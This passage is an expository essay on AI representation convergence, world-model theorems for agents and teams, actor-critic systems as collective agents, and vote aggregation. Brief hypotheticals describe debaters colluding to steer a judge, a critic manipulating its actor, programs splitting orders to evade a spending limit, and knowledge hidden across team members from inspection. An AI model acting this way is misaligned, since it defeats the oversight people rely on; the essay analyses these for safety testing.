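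The vec2vec method converts embeddings from both models into a common format and then into the format of either model. During training, other networks learn to tell translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. A translator could achieve this while turning embeddings of passages about dogs into convincing embeddings of passages about tax. Training therefore also requires that embeddings change little when translated to the other model's format and back, or converted to the common format and back, and that passages whose embeddings were close together before translation stay close afterwards.

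Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million embeddings from each model, using short passages from a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the nearest real embedding from the other model belonged to the same passage. The table shows how often it did. The first three rows cover text models with different underlying networks, for which comparing embeddings without translation almost never finds the matching passage.

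| Test | Passages to choose from | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| From text models to CLIP, which also learned from images | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to text models | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The translations also preserved enough meaning to be a security risk. For some pairs of models, another program reconstructed text from the translated embeddings, and this text revealed something about the original for up to 80% of the company emails in a sample. Someone who steals a database of embeddings may therefore learn about the original documents without knowing which model produced the embeddings.

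The method is unreliable even for ordinary text. With 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million, it found the correct match about 1% of the time, though 50,000 were enough for 81%. Results also depended on the random starting point. For two models built on the same underlying network, 14 out of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy, but for two unrelated models only 3 out of 15 did. The scores in the table come from the best of several runs, so they show that researchers can find a translation, but not that two programs would find one easily.

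### High similarity without a natural latent

A similarity score doesn't test mediation or redundancy, the two conditions for a natural latent. Suppose two networks are given the bicycle photograph that was cut into patches, and both represent only the bicycle's colour. If their representations are identical, the score is perfect. But colour doesn't explain why a wheel that leaves one patch continues in the next, so mediation fails. If both networks also represent a scratch that appears in only one patch, the score is still perfect, but the other patches don't reveal the scratch, so redundancy fails.

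Two networks can also hold exactly the same information and get a nearest-neighbour score of zero. Suppose each represents eight temperatures as points on a line, the first in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and the second in the order 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8. A temperature's position on either line determines its position on the other, but no temperature has the same nearest neighbour on both lines. So the score can't be converted into a limit, in bits, on how much of one latent remains unknown to someone who has the other.

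Translation accuracy gives such a limit, though Jha and colleagues don't calculate it. Identifying one of 8,192 equally likely passages takes 13 bits. In the worst pair in the first row of the table, the match is wrong 18% of the time. A standard inequality then implies that the translated embedding leaves at most about 3 bits of uncertainty about the passage.

The existence of a translation between embeddings is less significant than it seems, because an embedding that identifies its passage determines every other embedding of that passage. Similarly, if two library catalogues each give every book its own number, a book's number in one determines its number in the other, even if the numbers are arbitrary. The surprising result is that vec2vec found the translation without being given pairs of embeddings of the same passage. The theorem allows the function between Alice's and Bob's latents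 to be infeasible to compute, so this result is somewhat reassuring. But it doesn't show that either model has a natural latent, because the experiment doesn't divide the text into two parts and test whether an embedding explains the dependence between them.

### What agents with different goals remember

The networks in these experiments mostly learned to predict or match data, whereas agents with different goals may have reason to remember different things. *Natural Abstraction*, an essay on convergent preferences over information, studies this with a simple game. An agent sees the state of the world and writes itself a note, chosen from a limited number of possible messages. It then chooses an action using only the note. The question is when agents with different utility functions would want to write the same note.

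The statistician David Blackwell proved that one way of writing notes is at least as good as another for every possible utility function if and only if someone could produce the second note from the first, perhaps by adding noise. A note that gives the date is therefore at least as good as one that gives only the month. But the month can't be worked out from the day of the week, or the day of the week from the month, so some agents would prefer a note that gives only the month and others a note that gives only the day of the week. When notes are the same size and sort states without randomness, no way of writing them is best for every agent.

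Agents agree more when they share a world in which the same facts help them reach many different outcomes. One of the essay's examples works like a machine with a light that has four colours and a dial that has five positions, all equally likely. To get any outcome, an agent must name it and correctly state either the colour or the position. The correct position always works, but the correct colour fails 1% of the time. If the note can hold four different messages, recording the colour succeeds 99% of the time and recording the position at most 80%, so every agent records the colour. If the note can hold five, recording the position always succeeds, so every agent records the position.

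Agents with the same memory therefore keep the same information even when they want different outcomes. But agents with 4 and 5 messages keep entirely different information, even if they want the same outcome, because the colour reveals nothing about the position. In another of the essay's examples, agents agree when their notes hold 4 messages, disagree at 5 to 13 because each keeps what it wants most, and agree again at 14.

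These worlds are designed to make a point, and the essay doesn't claim that real environments resemble them. It also assumes that agents always make the best use of their notes and that thinking uses no resources. Still, the examples are a reason not to assume that a small model's concepts are coarser versions of a large model's.

### The observer's choices

A philosophical objection from 2026 is that convergence depends on the observer's choices. To describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, physicists must decide which arrangements of molecules count as the same. Someone interested only in the position of one molecule would group the arrangements differently. People also choose which instruments to use and where to point them, and a microscope and a satellite record the world at different scales. On this view, today's networks agree because they have similar designs and learn from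 text and photographs that people made for human purposes. More kinds of data would widen this shared perspective, but the data would still come from human instruments.

Defenders of natural abstraction can answer that the physics leaves the observer less choice than this suggests. Molecules move chaotically, so even for someone who cares about only one molecule, there is soon no better summary of an earlier measurement than the temperature, pressure and volume. Observers can also extend their senses, as people did with thermal cameras. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need also has reason to learn concepts useful for many goals.

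The answer about gases is good, but the other two only make convergence more likely. An agent with limited memory still has to choose which concepts to learn, and no theorem shows that different agents will choose the same ones. The disagreement matters more for a program that learns mainly from radio signals or chemical measurements than for programs that all learn from human text, which both sides expect to share everyday concepts. The gap between vision and language models gives the critics some support, because the networks organise the world differently even though photographs and captions both describe it at a human scale.

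### Mixed teams and teams of copies

None of these experiments involved a team of agents, so applying their results to one is an inference. The evidence that language models from different developers organise text in compatible ways is fairly good for everyday text and much weaker for specialised material. Given the failure on medical records, two models that are compatible on everyday English may not be compatible on a hospital's files. An engineer should therefore test the models on the kind of documents the team will handle.

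Combining a vision model with a language model needs more care. If the vision model inspects photographs of welds and the language model plans the repairs, both may recognise a crack but differ in which cracks they treat as similar. The vision model could send measurements of each crack instead of a label. Models trained on both text and images may have less of this problem, since the main tests used networks trained on only one.

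A team of copies of one model avoids the translation problem because the copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same input therefore produces the same representation in each copy, apart from small differences in computation. Agreement between copies is no evidence that a concept is natural, because they would also agree about an accidental quirk of their training. Finding a concept in models from several developers is better evidence that it comes from the world, though the models may have learned it from the same websites.

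Copies that have read different files can still misunderstand each other, and further training them separately can change their weights. The translation experiment suggests that related models remain fairly compatible even then, since some embeddings from models with the same underlying network matched correctly without translation. Engineers therefore have a reason to use copies when they want smooth communication, but wanting a second opinion is a reason to use different models and do the extra work of checking that they mean the same thing.

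## A team that can reach many different goals

Comparing representations usually requires access to the numbers inside a network. Another approach is to infer what an agent must know from what it can achieve. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof shows much less, because the "model" could be a rule to take the same action in every state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a clearer result: a policy that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment.

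A policy here is a rule that turns a goal and everything that has happened so far into the next action. A world model is a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. The table may contain errors, but they must have a known limit.

### Goal depth and failure rate

A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the length of the longest list. If a robot must clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger, its goal has depth 3.

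An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.5 achieves it at least 30% of the time.

For such an agent, someone who sees only its choices can estimate any transition probability p with an error of at most

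|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where p̂ is the estimate.

### How an agent's bets reveal its model

This example is not from the paper. A robot stands in front of a sticky door. Each push has a 70% chance of opening the door, which then swings shut so the robot can come back and try again. An engineer who doesn't know the 70% gives the robot a goal with two ways to succeed. It can flash its light and then get through the door at most k times in ten pushes, or sound its horn and then get through more than k times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so its first action is a bet on which result is more likely.

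The engineer asks for this first action with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best bet | Bets allowed at a failure rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Horn | Horn |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Horn | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Light | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Light | Light |

A perfect agent switches from the horn to the light at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10 = 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might first choose the light at k = 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. Each of the ten pushes involves two sub-goals, one for returning to the door and pushing it and one for the result. Adding the opening signal gives a depth of 21, and the published bound is √(0.42 / 10), or about 0.20.

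Repeating these questions for every state, action and outcome fills in the whole table. With a thousand pushes instead of ten, the bound falls to about 0.02, and even a failure rate of 0.9 raises it only to about 0.05. The bound is less informative for rare events. If another door opens once in a thousand pushes, the bound for ten pushes is about 0.014, fourteen times the true probability, so the agent could believe that this door never opens and still satisfy the theorem.

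Richens and colleagues say that the policy encodes the model, which doesn't show that the agent plans with it. They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the estimates were still good on average. Because these agents planned with an explicit model, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model, but not that agents built without one acquire one.

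*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) brings the theory closer to this experiment by proving a bound that depends on the agent's average failure rate instead of its worst.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

At depth 1, the published bound divides by zero, so it is uninformative. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent cares only about the next step, even optimal choices may give no information about any transition probability, so the problem isn't just a weakness of their method.

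Suppose pulling the sticky door works as often as pushing it. A short-sighted agent that wants the door open can always push, whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time. If one action works better, the agent needs to know which one, but not how well either works. The bets on ten pushes are harder because the better choice depends on the probability that a push opens the door.

### What the environment must be like

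The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. The environment must be stationary, meaning its transition probabilities never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also have at least two actions and choose between them without randomness.

Several of these conditions matter because the bets involve repeated attempts. If a failed push broke the door permanently, there could be no second push. If the hinges wore out, the probability of success would change over the ten pushes, so there would be no single probability to estimate. Office work meets neither condition, since an agent can't unsend an email and websites change from day to day.

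When the conditions hold, two agents that have never met must encode nearly the same transition probabilities. This is a kind of shared knowledge. But because the theorem takes the list of states as given, it doesn't show that the agents would divide the world into the same states, which is the harder question about natural abstractions.

### Randomness and partial observation

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Its proof allows agents that choose at random, provided that they fail less than half the time. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the light and the horn by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

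Cifuentes also allows agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. Because there is no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the door and push it as often as the goal requires. The agent needs knowledge only for the opening bet. Cifuentes admits that this is odd, since the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. He points out that the result might be false if slowness were penalised or if goals were about what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all goals about its observations without knowing any transition probabilities.

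In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead assume that someone can reset the environment and repeat an earlier history, at least approximately. The agent's choices then reveal a model of how its observations change, rather than of the hidden states behind them.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. At the sticky door, a perfect agent would bet on three openings in a row (probability 0.34) over a single failure (0.30), and on a single failure over four openings in a row (0.24). These two choices alone show that the door's chance of opening on each try is between 0.68 and 0.72.

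### The team as one policy

These results are about a single agent, and Richens and colleagues don't extend theirs to teams, as this paragraph does. Their proof doesn't depend on how the policy works internally, so the actions can come from one program or several. If a team observes the whole state and has a low enough failure rate for every goal up to some depth, the bound applies to its joint policy, the rule that determines what all the members do. This holds whether or not the team counts as a single agent in a causal model.

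Suppose two programs steer one robot around a warehouse with 20 states and 5 actions. One program has a model of the transitions from the ten northern states, and the other has a model of those from the ten southern states. The program whose model covers the robot's current state chooses the robot's action, and each program can send the robot to the other's half. If a goal involves a bet on a southern door, a simple rule lets the southern program choose the opening signal.

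An engineer who queries the team can recover the transition probabilities for all 100 combinations of state and action. Querying the northern program alone recovers only 50, because its bets about the south are guesses. The team as a whole has a complete model that neither program has alone.

A team can have all the information it needs and still be unable to combine it. Suppose a northern door opens 90% of the time and a southern door 60% of the time, and the goal is to get through the northern door three times in a row or the southern door twice in a row. The chances of success are 0.73 and 0.36, but neither program can compare them without a message from the other. If they choose the southern door, they are only about half as likely to succeed as they could be. The extraction procedure never requires them to compare two doors, so an engineer could recover a complete model from a team that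 can't plan with it.

### Members who can't consult each other

The knowledge can stay divided only if the members can consult each other, or pass decisions on, before acting. Suppose instead that each program has its own robot, and both must act as soon as they hear the goal. The engineer can word the goal so that the first robot has to place the bet with its own light or horn, while the second robot's first action is fixed. The first program must then bet correctly on every door, including those in the south. The engineer can do the same with the second robot, so the second program must also be able to bet correctly on every door.

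If this team still has a low failure rate for every goal, each program must encode the whole model by itself. So a team whose members can't consult each other can't both divide knowledge among them and reliably reach every goal. This conclusion relies on goals that specify individual actions, which the theorem's definition includes but real tasks may not.

### Private observations and continued learning

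Members of real teams often see different things. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives the standard description of such a team, in which the members share an objective but each acts on its own history of observations and actions. The original theorem doesn't apply because no member observes the full state.

Cifuentes's argument seems to extend to this case, since members can wander at random without seeing the same things or coordinating. But it requires the team to be good at goals that it can't tell it has achieved. If the goals are instead about what the members observe, the guarantee does not hold where they have no sensors. For example, if no member can detect whether a door has opened, the team can do its job without knowing how often the door opens.

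Learning causes different problems depending on who counts as the agent. For a single member, the other members are part of the environment, so the environment stops being stationary when they learn. For the team as a whole, the warehouse may stay the same while the joint policy changes. An engineer who asks about k = 6 on Monday and k = 7 on Friday may then be combining answers from two different policies. The engineer can avoid this by putting both questions to the same saved copy of the team. A saved copy doesn't help if the team learns on the job, because the team has to place its first bet before it has learned anything and so may not meet the required failure rate.

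*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in. Suppose the agent always reaches a fork where it should turn left in one environment and right in another. A wrong turn loses 10 points, and the agent averages within 1 point of the best possible score in both. If later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, the paper's theorem implies that the agent's memory at the fork must differ between the two environments, enough that someone who saw only that memory could identify the environment at least about 90% of the time if both were equally likely. In a team, this memory could be divided among the members.

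Keeping the team's knowledge up to date is also a practical problem. *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026), a position paper on robot teams, warns that a team may not perform better even if each robot improves its own policy. It cites earlier work on teams with slow communication, which found that it helped for each robot to keep one model of itself and another of the team.

### Inspecting the parts one at a time

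An engineer who checks each member separately may therefore miss information that the team holds as a whole. In the warehouse, separate checks would at least find the two halves, but the information could be deliberately divided so that they would reveal nothing about the doors. For each door, one program could store a random number between 0 and 1, while the other stores the fractional part of the sum of that number and the door's probability. If the random number for the sticky door is 0.85 and the door's probability is 0.70, the sum is 1.55, so the second program stores 0.55. Neither stored number gives any information about the door by itself, but the probability can be calculated from the two together.

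Some teams also have an explicit joint model only during training. In *MA-JEPA* (2026), a system for training several agents together, a joint predictor forecasts the results of their combined actions. After training, each agent runs only its local parts, so the deployed team has no joint predictor, although one helped to shape every member's policy. Unless the team can achieve a wide range of goals, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policies still encode what the predictor learned.

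The safer test is to question the whole team with its usual messages and decision rules in place. The warehouse has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With ten attempts per bet, four well-chosen questions are enough for each combination, or about 8,000 questions in all. A team that works with software or documents has far more possible states, and Richens and colleagues leave methods for such environments to future work.

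## An actor and a critic that together behave as one agent

A system can seem to pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues. In actor-critic learning, a common way of training AI systems, one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training makes the actor choose actions with a high predicted reward and makes the critic's predictions more accurate. Together they seem to maximise the actual reward, although neither does so alone.

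This matters for safety because researchers use causal diagrams to work out what an AI system has a reason to influence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. An analyst could reasonably draw a diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is just part of the machinery. The usual analysis would then wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or the reward.

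Kenton and colleagues answer that the correct diagram has two agents with different utilities. They add, without proof, that a simpler diagram with one agent that maximises the reward is also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this using a general definition of a collective agent, which is a group whose joint behaviour an observer can predict well by treating the group as one agent.

### Policies that respond to other mechanisms

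Both papers build on causal games, a framework from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A causal game is a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows from causes to effects. Each of these variables has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. A decision's mechanism is a policy, and a chance event's mechanism is a set of probabilities. The framework treats these mechanisms as variables too, so one mechanism can depend on another.

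Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on the middle of three squares. Because of ice, it reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, that probability falls to 0.30 and the mouse does better by choosing left, so its policy depends on the mechanism of the ice.

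The mouse can adapt to a change only if it has a chance to learn about it. If an experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by changing the ice for every trial, the mouse can learn from the early trials and switch sides. If the experimenter changes the ice for a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, its policy stays the same.

Including mechanisms in a diagram can also reveal an influence that an ordinary diagram leaves out. Suppose a recommender system maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it has no incentive to change the user's opinions. If the model was fitted to past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the recommender's policy. The system would then be adapting to its own effect on people.

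Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

Jørgensen and colleagues make the definition depend on a standard of rationality, which determines the acceptable policies for each setting of the other mechanisms. Their main standard is best response, under which a policy is acceptable if no other policy has a higher expected utility. A decision is an agent for a given utility if its policy is acceptable in every setting. It is a non-trivial agent if it also behaves differently in at least two settings given the same inputs. The mouse is a non-trivial agent because it chooses right on one kind of ice and left on the other.

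### A simpler model with the same effects

Causal abstraction is a test of whether a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. Write V for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. One map, τ, translates the values of the variables, and another, ω, translates interventions on the mechanisms. The simple model is an abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

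P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y)).

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model. If the detailed model has several equilibria, the simple model must match all of them. The simple model can leave out variables.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that the connection between the simple and detailed models becomes very weak if the test allows few interventions. If it allows none, the simple model only has to match what normally happens, so the test can't distinguish a robot that always pushes doors from one that pushes because pushing works. To rule out such cases, *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines a strong abstraction, which Jørgensen and colleagues adapt to mechanisms. In their version, every setting of the simple model's mechanisms must correspond to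 some intervention in the detailed model.

### How the critic drops out

The actor-critic model in the paper has two actions, two states and a reward that either arrives or doesn't. If action a leads to state 1 with probability sₐ, and the reward arrives with probability r₀ in state 0 and r₁ in state 1, the critic rates the action at

Q(a) = sₐr₁ + (1 − sₐ)r₀.

This is the action's expected reward. The actor takes the action with the higher rating, as a single agent would to maximise the reward. The one-agent model therefore leaves out the critic and both parts' utilities, and keeps only the action, the state and the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong abstraction, and that its one decision is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward.

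The figures in this example are not from the paper. A robot can push or pull a door. Pushing leaves it open 70% of the time, and pulling 20%. The reward arrives with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut. The table shows what happens if someone reverses the hinges, so that pulling works better, or if the owner changes the reward to favour a shut door.

| Situation | Critic's rating of pushing | Critic's rating of pulling | Action |
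|---|---|---|---|
| Original door and reward | 0.66 | 0.26 | Push |
| Hinges reversed | 0.26 | 0.66 | Pull |
| Reward for a shut door | 0.34 | 0.74 | Pull |
| Both changes | 0.74 | 0.34 | Push |

The one-agent model predicts the same action in every row. It also resolves Christiano's problem. The door now lies on the path from the action to the agent's utility, so the usual analysis correctly shows that the system has a reason to influence the door.

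But the one-agent model has no variable for the critic, so it can't predict what happens when someone interferes with the critic. If an attacker makes the critic rate pulling at 0.9, the robot pulls the original door and usually fails to open it.

### What the critic has to know

The proof relies on the critic rating both actions correctly, but the critic's objective only scores its prediction for the action the actor takes. Suppose the critic wrongly rates pushing at 0.10 and correctly rates pulling at 0.26. The actor pulls, so only the critic's correct prediction is scored. Neither can do better by changing alone, but the pair gets an average reward of 0.26 instead of the 0.66 it would get by pushing. Engineers usually make the actor try other actions occasionally, which would expose the mistake.

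The result could also change if the critic took the actor's reaction into account. In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues define first-mover rationality, where an agent chooses assuming that the others will adapt to its choice. They don't apply it to the critic, but the robot example illustrates what could happen. The critic minimises its squared error, and since the reward is either 0 or 1, even a correct prediction of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is about 0.22 for pushing and 0.19 for pulling. The reward from pulling is easier to predict, so a first-mover critic would underrate pushing to make the actor pull, and the pair would no longer pursue the reward.

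In the paper's own example, first-mover rationality creates a collective agent instead of breaking one up. The example is like two programs that each choose an old or a new file format. Both score 2 if they both choose the new format, 1 if they both choose the old one, and 0 if they choose differently. Under best response, both can keep choosing the old format because neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model then fails, because a single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. If each program instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick the new format and the one-agent model works.

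Two agents can share a goal without forming a collective agent. The procedure that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents doesn't make this distinction. When a human and a robot have the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is a mistake.

### A proposition against emergence

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition meant to rule out non-trivial agency in the simple model. It has three conditions:

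- The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The decision's inputs translate one-to-one, so that no two combinations of inputs in the detailed model become the same combination in the simple one.
- The mechanisms behind the decision in the detailed model don't respond to any other mechanism.

For the proof, take any two settings of the simple model's other mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting can be produced by an intervention in the detailed model. The members' policies are the same after both interventions. Because the translation is one-to-one, the decision in the simple model also behaves the same way in both settings, so it isn't a non-trivial agent.

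The condition about inputs is necessary because merging inputs can make a fixed policy look flexible. Suppose a program orders road salt only on freezing days, but the simple model records both chilly and freezing days as "cold". If the share of cold days that are freezing rises from 10% to 50%, the program orders salt on 50% of cold days instead of 10%, so it seems to have adapted although its policy hasn't changed.

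But the published conditions seem to leave a gap. Suppose the robot's actor has a fixed policy of taking whichever action the critic rates higher, so only the critic learns. The actor's mechanism then doesn't respond to any other mechanism. The one-agent model still leaves out the critic, so the model's decision has no inputs to merge. Replacing the actor's policy with "always push" or "always pull" produces every setting of that decision. All three conditions therefore hold, but the robot still switches to pulling when someone reverses the hinges. The proof works if the simple model must also keep every variable that the decision depends on in the detailed model.

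### Language models with frozen weights

Most language models in use have frozen weights, which no longer change after training, but they can still adapt within a conversation because everything said so far is part of their input. Frozen weights alone may therefore not be enough for the proposition to apply. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language-model agents in another appendix but don't mention frozen weights, so the test that follows goes beyond their paper.

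According to Kenton and colleagues, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent by itself. They compare it to a thermostat, which doesn't adapt if someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent, as do a policy and the training that produced it. A language model, however, may do some of its adapting after training.

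Suppose two language-model programs with frozen weights order printer ink together. Supplier A delivers on time 90% of the time, and supplier B 50%. The programs place five trial orders with each supplier, then give the main order to whichever was on time more often, or toss a coin if they tie. They choose A about 92% of the time. If the suppliers' rates were swapped, the programs would choose A about 8% of the time.

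If the one-agent model includes the trial results as inputs, the team isn't a non-trivial agent, because given the same ten results it makes the same choice however reliable the suppliers are. If the model leaves out the trial results, the team's behaviour depends on the suppliers, and the team is a non-trivial agent under any standard of rationality that allows occasional mistakes. This is the same gap as in the proposition, with the trial results in place of the critic's ratings.

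*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) had already made a related criticism, that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse can therefore count as an agent or not, depending on whether the diagram shows mechanisms separately.

The description of the ink team that leaves out the trial results is more useful for safety, because it shows that the team changes its behaviour to get ink on time. An engineer can check this as an experimenter would with the mouse, by changing the suppliers' reliability. A change before the trials should affect the main order, but a change after them shouldn't. Frozen weights are a reason to expect no adaptation only if the programs can't learn about the change before they act.

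This is a problem for one use that Jørgensen and colleagues suggest for their proposition. In AI debate, two language models argue against each other, and a judge uses their arguments to reach an answer. Debate stops being a safeguard if the debaters form a collective agent with a goal other than truthful argument, and the proposition might help to rule this out. But suppose developers had accidentally trained both debaters to steer judges towards the same wrong answer and then frozen their weights. In a model that includes the whole transcript as input, the debaters together would still not count as a non-trivial agent. That is correct under the definition, but it doesn't show that they are opposing each other.

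### Goals and translations that explain too much

If the utility is constant, no action is better than another, so any behaviour is a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this, but their non-triviality requirement only partly solves the problem. It excludes the rock in the pipe, but a weathervane still counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility, because it turns when the wind changes. An engineer also needs to know a group's utility, and what that utility predicts, to learn something from the claim that the group is an agent.

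MacDermott and colleagues measure this by how much better a utility predicts behaviour than random guesses do. They use whichever level of competence at pursuing that utility best predicts the behaviour. If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, assuming it is trying to get the cheese reduces the uncertainty about each move from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the mouse scores about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit. A constant utility always scores zero, because its predictions are no better than random guesses.

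The measure has its own weaknesses. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. The score reflects behaviour only in situations that have come up, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early move leads them into different parts of a maze. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring behaviour under interventions, which would combine their approach with that of Kenton and colleagues.

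The translation between the models can also make the simple model appear to fit when it doesn't. Jørgensen and colleagues require each mechanism in the simple model to have its own translation, but place no other restrictions on ω because they think further limits should depend on the application. That freedom may be a problem, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves for single neural networks that if any translation is allowed, then under mild conditions any algorithm perfectly matches any deep network. In its experiments, even networks with random weights matched almost perfectly. Testing on new data doesn't solve this problem, because the translations also worked on data that the researchers hadn't used to find them.

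Allowing only linear translations, which are much simpler, reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear translation can combine unrelated features of a network to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. The actor-critic result doesn't have this problem because its translation leaves every value unchanged. The risk is greater in the paper's simulation of countries that vote, where a neural network learned the translation.

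Even with a sensible utility and a simple translation, nobody can yet tell from a group's design whether it will become a collective agent. The actor-critic proof covers one small model, and the proposition gives conditions only for ruling agency out. Jørgensen and colleagues call for a fuller theory. Their models also cover only policies that have settled into an equilibrium, not programs that keep changing their strategies in response to one another, as programs trained together sometimes do.

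### Agency and the frame of reference

If so many choices affect whether a group counts as an agent, the question may have no single answer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is true of every system. They describe agency as having four parts: a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having goals, and adapting to pursue them. Deciding whether a system has any one of these requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call these choices, taken together, a reference frame.

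One of their examples, from the physicist Niels Bohr, is a person using a stick. An observer could count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables an observer includes. Kenton and colleagues say the results of their own method also depend on this choice. If a diagram leaves out a decision but includes its effects, the method labels those effects as decisions.

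We have to choose what counts as a goal, because even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing that. We also have to choose what counts as adaptation, because a fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy counts. The two descriptions of the ink team differ in the same way.

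Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof. Their examples are convincing evidence that a frame is needed, but calling the choice of frame arbitrary goes too far, since they themselves mention that frames could be judged by how well they predict or explain. Causal abstraction adds a way to check whether two frames are consistent. The one-agent and two-agent models of the robot contain different numbers of agents, but they predict the same behaviour if someone changes the door or the reward. Only the two-agent model can predict what happens if someone changes the critic.

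An engineer should therefore choose the frame to suit the change they are worried about. If they worry that a group of purchasing programs will get around a new spending limit, the model has to include the limit and any way the programs could learn about it. The engineer can then impose the limit in a test environment and see whether the programs start splitting large orders into small ones.

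## Groups that vote or pool their forecasts

Whether a group that votes or averages its members' forecasts behaves as one agent depends on the rule used to combine the votes or forecasts, whereas for an actor and a critic it depends on how they divide the work. With the same members, one rule can give the group a consistent view to act on while another gives it contradictory views.

Suppose three language models have to decide whether to order ink from a new supplier. They agree to order if and only if the ink fits the printers and the supplier is reliable.

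| | The ink fits | The supplier is reliable | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A purchasing program will place the order if it acts on the group's first two answers, but not if it acts on the third. Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges, and they call it the doctrinal paradox.

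### List and Pettit's theorem

Other rules of this kind do no better than majority voting. The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved in 2002 that if a group judges at least two premises and their conjunction, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent (universal domain).
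- Swapping two members' votes never changes the result (anonymity).
- The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question (systematicity).
- The group's answers are complete and consistent, and include everything that follows logically from them.

The proof for three models starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of yes votes matters and that the same number always gives the same result. The group must also accept either a statement or its denial, but not both. If one model accepts a statement, the other two accept its denial, so the group must accept either statements with exactly one vote or those with exactly two, but not both. In the table, each premise has two votes and the conjunction has one. If the group accepts statements with two votes, it accepts both premises but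 rejects the conjunction, which is inconsistent. If it accepts those with one vote, it rejects both premises but accepts the conjunction, which is also inconsistent.

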